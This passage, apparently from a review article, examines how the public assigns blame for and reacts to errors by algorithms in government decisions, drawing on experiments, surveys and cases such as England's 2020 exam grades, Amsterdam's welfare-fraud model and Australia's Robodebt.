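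The researchers also varied the reason the system gave. Participants read either no reason, an ordinary one, such as a lack of experience, or a discriminatory one, such as that Taylor is a woman. The table shows how strongly the reason and the outcome affected blame, measured by partial eta squared. This is roughly the share of the differences between people's answers that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

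| Who received the blame | Reason given: job study | Reason given: two hospital studies | Whether Taylor died: two hospital studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 0.01 | 0.02 and 0.00 | 0.02 and 0.04 |
| Developer | 0.17 | 0.06 and 0.07 | 0.02 and 0.03 |
| User (the firm or hospital) | 0.08 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.07 and 0.08 |

When the system gave a discriminatory reason, blame increased mainly for the developer, and when Taylor died, it increased mainly for the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it can control. A developer can influence how a system reaches its decisions, while a hospital can decide whether to rely on it for emergency patients. People blamed the humans as much when the system gave an ordinary reason as when it gave none. This is evidence against the hope that systems which explain themselves will help the public see which human is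 responsible.

How much participants blamed the AI system depended mostly on whether they thought a machine could be to blame. In their written comments, 417 stressed the machine's part in the decision or said outright that it was to blame, while 174 rejected the idea. The 417 gave the system about 1.8 points more blame than other participants did. They also gave the developer 0.3 points more, and the firm or hospital about the same. In these studies, blaming the machine did not reduce the blame given to others. Similarly, when the algorithm in Ozer and colleagues' study gave bad advice, respondents blamed it but didn't blame the judge any less.

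Who gets the blame may depend on whether a survey uses separate scales, which let people blame everyone at once, or asks them to divide a fixed amount. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes research on real cases such as racist photo tagging. Participants tended to blame an AI more when they saw it as having a humanlike mind, an impression the researcher sometimes encouraged by giving it a name, an age, a height and hobbies. When participants had to divide the blame, they tended to assign less of it to the company. If people must divide 100 points of blame, some will move from the agency to the machine, because every point given to the machine is taken from someone else. Such a survey is a poor guide to how citizens will react to a real failure, since their anger has no fixed total, but it may be a better guide to how a court or an inquiry will divide up compensation.

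Lima and colleagues studied a private employer and a hospital, and included no version in which a human made the decision, so their results can't show whether using AI reduces an organisation's blame. But the results may help explain the Dutch finding about in-house systems. An agency that writes its own software, rather than buying it, is the developer as well as the user, and discrimination is the kind of failure for which people blame developers most.

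### Harsh on the machine, no harsher on the agency

People in the vignette experiments rated a machine's mistake as less acceptable and less fair than a human's. Yet the studies of public bodies mostly found that people blamed authorities no more for a machine's mistake than for a human's, and in China they blamed them less. These results are compatible because acceptability depends on what happened and how, while blame depends on what someone intended, could have foreseen and could have prevented.

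Suppose a program refuses a valid claim because it can't read a crumpled payslip. The claimant may think this is a ridiculous way to decide who gets help and want the agency to scrap the program. But she may also believe that the manager who bought it was told it worked, and that nobody meant her any harm. She would then rate the program as terrible and the manager as middling. If a clerk had refused the same claim out of spite, she might be furious with the people involved but have no complaint about the agency's procedures.

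Bigman and colleagues found that people were less inclined to blame a company for algorithmic discrimination than for human discrimination, but their opinion of the company still fell. An agency could likewise face less outrage after an automated failure and still lose the public's confidence in its competence. Less blame also doesn't mean that people will accept the decision. RAND's respondents were, if anything, more willing to complain about a wrongful denial by an algorithm than about one by an official.

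Anger is harder to predict than blame. Renier and colleagues found that an algorithm's mistake caused slightly more negative emotion than a human's, but Qin, Zhou and Zhong, in *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, found the reverse for both minor and severe errors in an experiment with 250 people. *For Me or Against Me?* reports that people who received an unfavourable decision themselves thought it fairer, and reacted less negatively, when it came from AI rather than a human. Neither of the last two studies concerned a public body, but they suggest that a person can take a refusal from a human more personally.

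An unchanged level of blame may also result from two changes that cancel out. An agency that automates its decisions might receive less blame because nobody acted with malice, and more because it handed over a decision that people think officials should make. If so, both of the predictions at the start of this section would be partly right. Some Americans believed the judge should have used her own judgement, which hints at the second effect. To distinguish the two effects, an experiment would have to ask respondents separately how much they blame the agency for the error and how much they blame it for using the machine.

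### Who people think should answer for the machine

Recent studies examine whom people want to hold to account, rather than whom they blame. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, told 978 people in China about an AI system that calculates a welfare payment for staff to confirm. The researchers varied who would answer for the system (the AI itself, its developers or the officials who operate it) and who would supervise them (political leaders, experts or citizens). Participants rated each arrangement for fairness, acceptance and trust.

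Participants preferred officials to answer for the system and least liked having the AI answer for itself. They also preferred supervision by citizens to supervision by political leaders or experts. The differences were small, with *d* at about 0.15 between officials and developers and only 0.03 between humans and AI. But nothing had gone wrong in the story, and Wang and colleagues expect people to care more about accountability after a failure. People in China may therefore blame the authorities less for an AI's error and still want an official to explain it.

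*Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* (2026), which reports three experiments with 1,135 people in China, supports the idea that accountability matters more when people lose out. When an AI system's decisions left citizens worse off, accountability influenced perceived legitimacy most. When the decisions benefited them, how well the system worked played a larger part. Good results might therefore be enough for an agency that uses AI to speed up permit approvals, while one that uses it to stop benefit payments would have a greater need for an official who can answer for the decision.

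Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that institutions should also pay attention when people blame the machine. Scholars have usually dismissed this as scapegoating, which protects the humans who designed and deployed the system. Killoran and Park agree that an AI system can't be morally responsible, but they think the complaints help locate the failure. "I don't know how it works" points to a lack of explanation, "I couldn't change what it decided" to a loss of human control, and "it should never allow that to happen" to a breach of basic standards. They propose using these complaints to guide investigations, but haven't tested whether this would find faults that an ordinary inquiry would miss.

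Their main example is a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, a private insurer that runs plans under Medicare, the US public health programme for older people. Families of patients who died allege that an algorithm denied care their doctors had approved, and that the company knew 90% of its denials were wrong. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made every coverage decision. If people judge such reviewers as they judged the bank employees in the study by Nyilasy and colleagues, that defence would shift more of the blame to the company's own staff.

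## Do people object to the errors, or to being judged by a machine at all?

Some Americans withheld support from police facial recognition even if it were perfectly accurate, which suggests another explanation for much of the evidence on machine error. People who seem intolerant of errors may instead believe that software has no right to decide who gets a benefit or who goes to jail, and a mistake gives them an occasion to say so.

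*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes a legal version of this argument, in which a government's authority depends on more than accurate decisions. Agencies must also act within the law, give reasons, let people take part and allow review of their decisions, and a program that made no errors could still fail to do any of these.

People who object to being judged by a machine may still accept it if it is accurate enough, or they may reject it however low its error rate. Either way, they should rate a machine's decision worse than an official's even when neither has made a mistake. But people who only expect machines to make more mistakes would do that too, so an experiment in which neither makes a mistake can't show by itself whether people object to the errors or to the machine.

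### What people expect from government AI

The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of OECD member countries, most of them wealthy democracies. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies would achieve each of six outcomes when using AI. Ratings of 6 or more counted as confident.

| Outcome | Confident |
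|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep oversight and the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where government uses AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

More people expected AI to make government better or cheaper than expected government to use it fairly and openly. This is only weak evidence that people object to how machines decide, because the gaps are modest and none of the six outcomes people were asked about was accuracy, so someone who fears wrongful refusals might have expressed that fear by doubting that AI will treat people fairly.

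In the survey, 35% of respondents were confident of none of the six outcomes. This group, which the OECD calls "very skeptical", would also include anyone who chose the neutral midpoint every time. On each question, about a quarter of people either chose the midpoint or said they didn't know. Many respondents may have had no settled view of government AI.

The survey also didn't measure how confident people were that human officials would treat them fairly. Officials might not have scored much better, since only 31% of respondents felt the political system lets people like them have a say. Considering AI and human officials together can change people's opinions of both. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes research in which thinking about AI made people more aware of human bias.

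Some of the doubt seems to be about the government more than the machine. People who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI. The best predictor of optimism was confidence that the government would regulate new technologies well. People may also be less wary of a specific use than of AI in general. In a separate OECD survey from 2024, 40% thought that using AI to help process applications for social programmes would be good for users, and 25% thought it would not.

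### The same decision from a person or a machine

Experiments can supply the human comparison that the OECD survey lacks. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany decisions on an asylum seeker's request to move nearer his sister, a mother's application for a daycare place and a student's application for a master's course. Some read letters signed by an official, while others read unsigned letters stating that the decision was fully automated. Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

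When the letter gave no reasons, the automated decision scored about 0.6 points lower than the official's. Neither decision contained an obvious mistake, so people seem to have objected to automation itself.

But the gap shrank to about 0.2 points when the letter explained the individual case. In the daycare scenario, for example, one version told the mother that the centres she had chosen were full, and another that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away. Explanations like these made officials' decisions seem fairer too, but they helped the automated decisions more. The remaining gap was less than 0.1 points for university admissions but still around 0.3 for daycare.

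In the researchers' estimates, an automated decision that explained why the applicant had failed scored about 0.6 points higher than an official's decision without any reasons, though they don't make this comparison themselves. In these scenarios, then, people minded the lack of an explanation more than the automation.

An explanation also helps people judge whether a decision is correct, so its effect doesn't show that they cared about fairness and not accuracy. A mother who learns that every centre was full has less cause to suspect that the software mishandled her form. Henning and Langenbach didn't ask participants how likely they thought a mistake was, so the explanations may have worked partly by making a mistake seem less likely.

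Henning and Langenbach cite a study by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), on policing, school admissions and refugee placement, as evidence that more human oversight can make automated public decisions seem fairer. People may value an official's authority, or they may just expect the official to catch errors, so the finding doesn't show whether they object to the errors or to being judged by a machine.

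The experiment in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* comes closer to separating the two objections. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich showed all 572 participants the same result, a pie chart dividing up the EU's annual budget, and varied only whether politicians, an AI system, or politicians acting on the system's suggestion would decide it.

The AI system acting alone scored worst on every measure. On a five-point scale, it scored about half a point lower than politicians for giving citizens a say and about a third of a point lower for the soundness of the process. People were also less willing to accept its budget, by about a third of a point, although the budget was identical. When politicians passed the system's suggestion, they scored lower than politicians acting alone only for giving citizens a say, by about a quarter of a point.

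Participants even thought the AI's budget was less likely than the politicians' to achieve its goals, such as better transport links and environmental protection (3.15 against 3.37 out of 5). The money went to the same places, so the plan can't explain the difference. Some participants may have expected politicians to carry it out better. But people who think a machine shouldn't decide may also come to believe that it decides badly. If so, low opinions of algorithms' accuracy in surveys may partly reflect an objection to their authority, and better error rates would change those opinions less than one might hope.

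The EU result may not carry over to a benefits office. The participants were volunteers, and most had a university education. An EU budget is also a political choice that people expect elected representatives to make. Benefits clerks are not elected, so replacing them with software takes less say away from voters than replacing a parliament would.

### Which official the machine replaces

*Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence* (Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey, 2022) found that which official a machine replaced mattered to at least some citizens. It shouldn't matter much if people objected to machines as such. In the conjoint experiment, 970 Americans imagined that they had applied for welfare and chose who should check their eligibility and whether their application was complete. The options were algorithms and officials of different races and genders, all with varying amounts of training.

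Being a human official rather than an algorithm raised a reviewer's chance of selection by about 10 percentage points. Having five or six years of training rather than less than one raised it by about 30 points, roughly three times as much. Training was the closest thing to competence in the profiles, but it isn't an error rate, and it's unclear what respondents thought a year of training meant for an algorithm.

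Black respondents preferred officials to algorithms overall, and preferred Black officials to others by more than 10 points. But they showed no clear preference between an algorithm and an official who was not Black, although the researchers had predicted that they would favour the algorithm. This comparison uses only part of the sample, so it could have missed a modest preference in either direction.

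The preference for Black officials seems more likely to come from Black respondents wanting a reviewer who would understand their situation than from expected efficiency. Respondents as a whole did not expect officials of one race to work more efficiently than those of another. They also thought officials were more likely than algorithms to apply equity, but no better or worse at applying rules consistently.

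Distrust of officials can even lead people to prefer a machine. Gaozhao and colleagues cite research by Miller and Keiser (2021) on traffic tickets, in which Black citizens, but not white ones, tended to view an automated system more favourably than police officers. People who feel this way clearly don't reject machine judgement outright. They may have met, or heard about, too many unfair officers.

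### Choosing the algorithm but preferring the human's decision

Most of these studies asked people to imagine a decision, but Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, let participants choose who would make a real one about their money. The 212 participants, nearly all students, came from a university laboratory's pool in Hamburg. Most of them worked in pairs and earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle. Each member of a pair then chose whether an algorithm or a person with no stake in the outcome should divide the tokens between the pair.

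Participants chose the algorithm over the human in about 64% of these choices. Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to choose it mainly when they feared bias. To test this, they told some participants which of two paintings their partner and the human decision-maker preferred, because even a shared taste in paintings can lead people to favour their own group. These participants chose the algorithm at almost the same rate as the others.

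Yet when participants later saw how their tokens had been divided, they rated human decisions as about a quarter of a point fairer on a seven-point scale. This comparison adjusts for the division, so participants weren't just reacting to better outcomes from humans. They were no happier with the result when they got the decision-maker they had chosen.

There was no correct way to divide the tokens, so the closest thing to an error was a division that followed no consistent principle, such as equal shares or rewarding effort. Such a division lowered fairness ratings by about 1.4 points, more than five times the effect of having an algorithm decide. Participants did not punish the algorithm significantly more than a human for inconsistency. However, only 3% of the humans' decisions were inconsistent, compared with 13% of the algorithm's, so the study provides little evidence about how people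 react to inconsistent humans.

Participants may have chosen the algorithm partly because they knew it drew on a survey in which several hundred people had said what they thought was fair. They may have been choosing the majority's view over one stranger's, and few government systems have that kind of public backing. The stakes were also small, with payments averaging less than nine euros. Even so, the study shows that people can choose a machine in advance and still like its decisions less when they receive them, which should worry any agency that relies on a poll taken before it introduces a system.

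### Bias, secrecy and the loss of human contact

If people mainly objected to being judged by a machine, the loss of human contact should reduce their support for a government more than other failings do. Schiff, Schiff and Pierson tested this with 1,460 American adults in *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence* (2021). Respondents read about an algorithm that their local government used to predict either whether a child was at risk of abuse or whether a defendant would miss trial.

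A comparison group read only about the algorithm's use. Other respondents also read that it was biased, that the officials relying on it couldn't see how it worked, or that it lacked human responsiveness (the empathy and flexibility an official can offer). All respondents then gave ratings from −10 to 10. The table shows how much each failing lowered the average rating.

| Failing | Feelings about the government's use of it | Trust in its decisions | Expected quality of services |
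|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.50 | −1.33 | −1.58 |
| Lack of transparency | −1.09 | −0.84 | −1.05 |
| Lack of human responsiveness | −0.78 | −0.41 | −0.73 |

Bias did the most damage, and the lack of human responsiveness did the least. The only effect of that lack clearly distinguishable from zero was a drop in people's feelings about the system. The ranking was similar for child welfare and the courts, and among liberals and conservatives.

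This is some evidence that accuracy matters to people. Bias often consists of errors, as when a system wrongly flags one group of parents more often than another, and a better system could make fewer of them. Respondents seemed to mind bias more than the loss of a sympathetic caseworker, which greater accuracy would not fix.

The study by Schiff and colleagues can't show how strongly people object to machines in general, though, because no participants read about a caseworker doing the same job as the algorithm. Anyone who thought a machine shouldn't assess parents would have given low ratings even in the comparison group, so the study measured only what people mind in addition to the use of an algorithm.

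### How much resistance could better accuracy remove?

In Bambauer and Risch's surveys, the preference for human decision-makers fell from 15 points above an even split to 10 when respondents learned that the human and the machine both had low error rates. This suggests that expecting more errors from the machine explains very roughly a third of the preference, and something else explains the rest. Even a third may be too high, because the preference hardly changed when respondents learned that both had high error rates.

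People may still object to being judged by a machine when it is accurate, but the accuracy can outweigh their objection, as it did for many of Bambauer and Risch's respondents and in Bansak and Paulson's pretrial scenario. The average respondent in these studies therefore saw being judged by a machine as a drawback, but not one that ruled it out.

However, an average can hide a minority who would reject the machine whatever its error rate. If one respondent in ten always chose the human, the other nine could still respond to error rates strongly enough to produce the same result. For police facial recognition, this minority is at most the 41% who withheld support from perfect software, since some of them may have been undecided. No comparable figure seems to exist for benefits or permits.

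Support for government AI also depends on how complex the task is. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, analysed surveys from late 2024 in which 987 people in the UK and 2,157 in Japan rated their support from 1 to 5. British respondents averaged 2.72 for simple routine tasks, slightly below the midpoint of 3, and 2.23 for complex ones. The Japanese averages were 3.08 and 2.75.

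These answers were strongly linked to beliefs about what AI can do. For each extra point of agreement on a seven-point scale that AI has many beneficial uses, support was about a third of a point higher for simple tasks and just under a quarter of a point higher for complex ones. Pickering and colleagues controlled for fear of AI and trust in government. This is still only a correlation, and people who like AI for other reasons may also call it beneficial. But if beliefs about benefits do increase support, evidence that AI performs well should too, perhaps most for routine work.

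Getting used to AI may not be enough to change people's views about its use in government. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 workers received tasks from either a human manager or an algorithmic "boss". When researchers surveyed the workers weeks later, the experience had little effect on their views about AI in government decisions, but factual information about the technology could change those views significantly.

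Accuracy probably helps most where people agree on what a mistake is and someone can check for one, as when software reads a payslip or decides whether a permit application is complete. It can help even when the stakes are high, since Bansak and Paulson's respondents were willing to judge pretrial decisions by their measured results. It helps less where officials must divide money or places among people with competing claims. A budget can't be accurate in the way a payslip reading can, and people in the EU experiment cared about who had decided it. The Hamburg students are an exception. They chose an algorithm for a task with no right answer, though the sums were small and they knew the algorithm reflected other people's views.

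Many welfare decisions combine both kinds of question. A program can check a claimant's income against tax records, but someone may still have to judge whether she had a good reason for missing an appointment. Better accuracy could lead people to accept AI for the first task without reducing their objection to its use for the second. A right of appeal may not overcome that objection, since it did little to change views in the study by Dong and colleagues. According to the Max Planck Society's account of that research, *Automatically disadvantaged*, the more people resented the use of AI in welfare decisions, the less they trusted a government that used it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) found that even when tasks were routine, hearing about AI's benefits left people feeling less in control, though it raised their trust in government.

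## How did the public react to real failures?

Public anger at a machine's errors shows a double standard only if people would have tolerated the same errors from staff. Researchers can test this in an experiment by giving a person and a machine the same mistake, but real failures don't allow such an exact comparison. The best cases are those where people did the same job before or after the machine. Two of these, England's exam grades in 2020 and a model Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation, have usable figures for both the people and the machine.

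### England's exam grades

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19, including GCSEs, which students in England take at about 16, and A levels, which they take at about 18 and often need for university. Instead, teachers sent in the grade they thought each student would most likely have got and ranked their students in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then had the grades adjusted using a statistical model, which it explained in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

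The model estimated how many of each grade a school's students were likely to earn in a subject, using the school's recent results and the current students' earlier exam results. It then gave out those grades in the order the teachers had ranked the students. In Ofqual's example, 6.7% of a school's students had got an A*, the top grade, over the past three years, and 19.1% had got an A or better. If this year's class of 30 had done about as well in earlier exams as those students had, about two would get an A* and about four an A, even if their teacher had recommended ten of each. The teachers' grades counted for more where a school had only a few students in a subject.

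Ofqual tested the model on results from 2019. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result. It predicted the exact grade about as often as ordinary markers give the grade a senior examiner would have given. But the test assumed that teachers had ranked their students correctly, so the model probably did worse in 2020.

Teachers often got grades wrong too. In earlier studies, mostly of predicted grades for university applications, about half of teachers' grades were right, a third were too high and a sixth were too low. Nobody can count the wrong grades in 2020 because students never sat the exams that the grades were meant to predict.

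About 40% of the A-level grades released in August were lower than teachers' estimates, according to the Institute for Government's *Four things government must learn from the A-level algorithm fiasco*. Most changes were of a single grade, but 3.6% of the roughly 718,000 grades, or about 26,000, moved by more than one. Strong students at schools with poor past results were especially likely to lose out, because the model allotted few top grades to those schools.

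On 17 August, the government abandoned the model and gave each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. That day, 75% of British adults in YouGov's poll *Do you think the UK government have handled the situation regarding pupils’* (2020) thought the government had handled the results badly. Bush (2020) reported in *A majority of UK voters think that teachers alone should set this* on a poll in which 52% agreed that teachers alone should set the grades, without moderation by Ofqual. The question didn't mention an algorithm, so some respondents may have objected to any outside check on teachers, including one by human examiners.

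The public got what it wanted, but it isn't clear that the teachers' grades were more accurate, and their mistakes mostly favoured students. In *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021) found that the teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average than those in earlier years, but introduced no substantial new bias for or against particular groups. Ofqual had calculated that using them would raise the share of A*s at A level from 7.7% to 13.9%.

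People who preferred the teachers' grades may therefore have been reacting to the kind of error rather than to who made it. A student whose grade is too low can lose a university place, while the harm from a grade that is too high falls on other people and is harder to see. YouGov's *Thinking about the current situation with pupils’ exam results* (2020) asked whether it would be worse for large numbers of pupils to get better results than they would probably have achieved, or for large numbers to get worse ones. Worse results were the greater concern for 32% and better results for 10%, while 47% thought the two equally bad. The direction of the errors can't explain a preference for teachers among that 47%.

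### Trust in grades with and without the algorithm

Two later surveys allow a better test, because in 2021 the exams were cancelled again and teachers set the grades without an algorithm. For each survey, YouGov questioned about 2,100 students, parents, teachers, employers and members of the public, first about the qualifications in general and then about that year's. The table combines results from Ofqual's *Perceptions of AS and A levels, GCSEs, and Applied General qualifications* (2021) and *Perceptions Survey Wave 20* (2022).

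| Share who agreed | 2020 survey: in general | 2020 survey: that year | 2021 survey: in general | 2021 survey: that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A levels are trusted | 82% | 29% | 83% | 32% |
| GCSEs are trusted | 75% | 27% | 73% | 32% |
| A-level standards are maintained | 50% | 20% | 45% | 25% |
| A-level appeals are fair (only people aware of the process) | 47% | 30% | 49% | 42% |

If the algorithm had been the main reason for distrust in 2020, trust should have recovered in 2021. It hardly did. People seem to have distrusted any grades awarded without exams, whether or not software had touched them. The 2020 figures don't even measure trust in the algorithm's own grades, because the survey came after the reversal and reminded respondents that students had received the higher of the two. Most of those grades were the teachers'. (The events of 2020 may also have damaged trust in the following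 year's grades, which would hide some of the algorithm's effect.)

Appeals are the exception. In 2020, people were 17 percentage points less likely to call that year's A-level appeals fair than to call appeals fair in general. In 2021, the gap was 7 points. The rules for appeals changed in other ways between the two years, but the difference suggests that the lack of a good way to challenge a grade was a separate complaint. Ofqual came to a similar view in *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020), which concluded that appeals after the results had been essential for students whose grades the model could not predict reliably. The government dropped the model before anyone could use those appeals.

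People directed much of their anger at ministers. YouGov found that 40% wanted the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, to resign and 21% wanted him to stay (TSE, 2020, *Even an overwhelming majority of Tory voters say the government have handled*). Public approval of the government fell to its lowest level that year, though it was still higher than before the 2019 election (Walker, 2020, *How much has the A-level debacle damaged the Conservatives?*). Using an algorithm did not protect the government from blame here, which fits the Dutch and American experiments better than the Chinese one.

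### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam provides a more direct test of whether humans and machines face the same standard, because the city measured its staff's errors as well as the model's. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, using an investigation by three news organisations that obtained the model and its results.

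Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit applicants at home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworkers' checks. The city wanted the model to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but a higher share of applications with real errors.

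Smart Check turned 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefit claims, into a risk score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, and in more than half of them the city had concluded that the case was worth investigating. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so problems were far more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants.

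The city first ran the model on applications it had already dealt with, so mistakes would have no consequences. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers and found the opposite pattern, with caseworkers more likely to investigate Dutch nationals and women without good reason.

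The developers adjusted how much weight the model gave to different groups in its training data, and the difference between nationalities almost vanished. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But when the city tried it on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

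In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot showing that the algorithm contained "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city went back to caseworkers, whose mistakes also fell more heavily on the groups that the model's mistakes had in the pilot.

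This looks like a double standard. The project team felt unable to continue because it could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, a standard the caseworkers had already failed to meet. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked the reporters, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" He added that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

But Smart Check would also have failed if held to the same standard as the caseworkers. The city built it to reduce investigations and find more real errors, and it did neither. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the excess of flags by raising the score needed for an investigation, but that this wouldn't have fixed the bias. The project manager wanted another year to improve the model. Refusing him was a decision about whether to keep paying for a model that might eventually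 outperform the caseworkers, when the city had already spent an estimated €500,000.

Accounts of the pilot also differ. The Pulitzer Center reports that a caseworker reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced caseworkers' screening, which would make a side-by-side comparison impossible. According to a summary on the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the results were positive on the measures the city had chosen, and the project ended because of the city council's concerns. The two journalistic accounts are more convincing on performance because the reporters worked from the pilot data, but the summary supports the idea that politics mattered as well as accuracy.

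The city didn't poll its residents, so the closest thing to a public reaction came from the Participation Council, a committee of 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. It called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, before the city had seen any test results. The council argued that using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Like the Germans who set equally tight limits for algorithms and human experts, the council was strict with both the algorithm and caseworkers. One of its longest-serving members, Anke van der Vliet, said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory.

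### California's vote on bail

In November 2020, about 56% of California voters rejected Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic assessments of the risk that a defendant would miss trial or commit another crime.

Voters had to decide on cash bail and algorithms together, so the result doesn't show that a majority rejected the algorithms. A voter who liked algorithms but wanted to keep cash bail had to vote no, as did one who wanted to abolish cash bail but thought the algorithms were biased. The bail industry campaigned against the change to protect its business, while some civil rights groups opposed it because they feared racial discrimination. Voters were also not asked to compare error rates. The vote shows only that a majority preferred the old system to this particular replacement, so it is much weaker evidence on this subject than the experiment by Bansak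 and Paulson.

### Having to prove the machine wrong

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their earnings. It compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. Where it had no better information, it spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights.

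This averaging produced false debts for people whose income varied. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 between July and December, then loses her job and claims a benefit from January to June. Her income averages A$500 a fortnight over the whole year. She truthfully reported earning nothing while on the benefit, but the system counts A$500 of undeclared income in each of those fortnights and sends her a bill.

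Before Robodebt, staff used the same tax records and sometimes averaged income themselves, but they usually asked employers for details or checked payslips before claiming money back. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. At its busiest, the automated scheme started about that many every week. It could do so because it left the checking to recipients, who had to find payslips that were sometimes years old or accept the debt.

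No reliable error rate exists for either method. Early in the scheme, officials reported that about one in five people who received a letter owed nothing. That figure included people who had been able to explain the difference, but not those who paid a false debt because they couldn't find their payslips. In 2019, the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully base a debt on an average alone. A court later put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, claimed from over 400,000 people.

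The political reaction to Robodebt was slow. The scheme had been in the news since early 2017, but voters re-elected the government in May 2019. Elections depend on many other things, so this is only weak evidence. Still, there was no immediate public revolt like the one that ended England's exam algorithm within days. That algorithm affected hundreds of thousands of families on the same morning, many of them middle-class, whereas Robodebt's letters reached people on benefits over several years. How harshly the public reacts to a machine's errors may depend on who is harmed and whether they are all harmed at once.

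Michigan's unemployment agency also made people answer accusations produced by software. According to the Pulitzer Center, the state falsely accused 40,000 people of fraud. When the agency reviewed its decisions, it overturned about nine in ten of the purely automated ones it checked first. It later found errors in close to half of the fraud findings involving staff. The second figure isn't a fair baseline for human error, because the same software had picked out the cases that staff worked on. Still, staff involvement did not make the accusations reliable, and this is much less well known than the software's failure.

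Someone who holds software and officials to the same standard would still condemn a process that is wrong most of the time, so anger at errors this frequent does not show a double standard. England's exam model is different because its measured accuracy was close to that of ordinary marking. People complained less about how many grades were wrong than about capable students losing places because of their school's past results.

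The Dutch childcare benefits scandal stands out for the severity of its consequences. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes people losing their homes because they could not pay their rent or mortgage. The risk model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often, and no official meaningfully oversaw what it learned. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021. If the wrong flags had led only to short phone calls, the errors would have been the same, but the government would probably not have resigned.

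### When a policy gets the algorithm's name

In several of these cases, a person who applied the same rule by hand would have done much the same harm. Britain's grading algorithm did what ministers asked for. They had told Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to other years, but teachers had recommended nearly twice as many A*s as students got in 2019. Any method that followed the instruction would have had to lower a large share of the teachers' grades. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, still told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The Institute for Government argued at the time that humans were to blame, not the algorithm.

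The method still influenced which students were disappointed, even though ministers had chosen how many would be. A panel of examiners with the same instruction could have looked at a student's work before lowering her grade, while the model used only her rank and her school's record.

Robodebt relied even less on complex technology. Dividing a yearly income by 26 to get a fortnightly average is simple arithmetic, and the important decisions were to treat the result as proof and to make the recipient disprove it. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law, but officials went ahead without one.

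The Dutch tax authority used to reclaim a family's whole childcare allowance over a small mistake or a missing document, a practice that a parliamentary inquiry condemned in 2020. The practice turned minor errors into debts of tens of thousands of euros, whether a person or an algorithm had found them. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* argues that reforming the algorithms will not be enough, because the systems came out of a political climate in which people with low incomes or an immigrant background were treated as suspects.

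The same question now arises in South Africa, where the Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand a month (about US$23) to people with no income. Under rules from 2022, people could apply only online, and the system automatically checked their bank accounts and government databases. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026) that the system could count any deposit as income, including a loan or money received for someone else. Appeals were also online only. The number of people on the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million by 2022.

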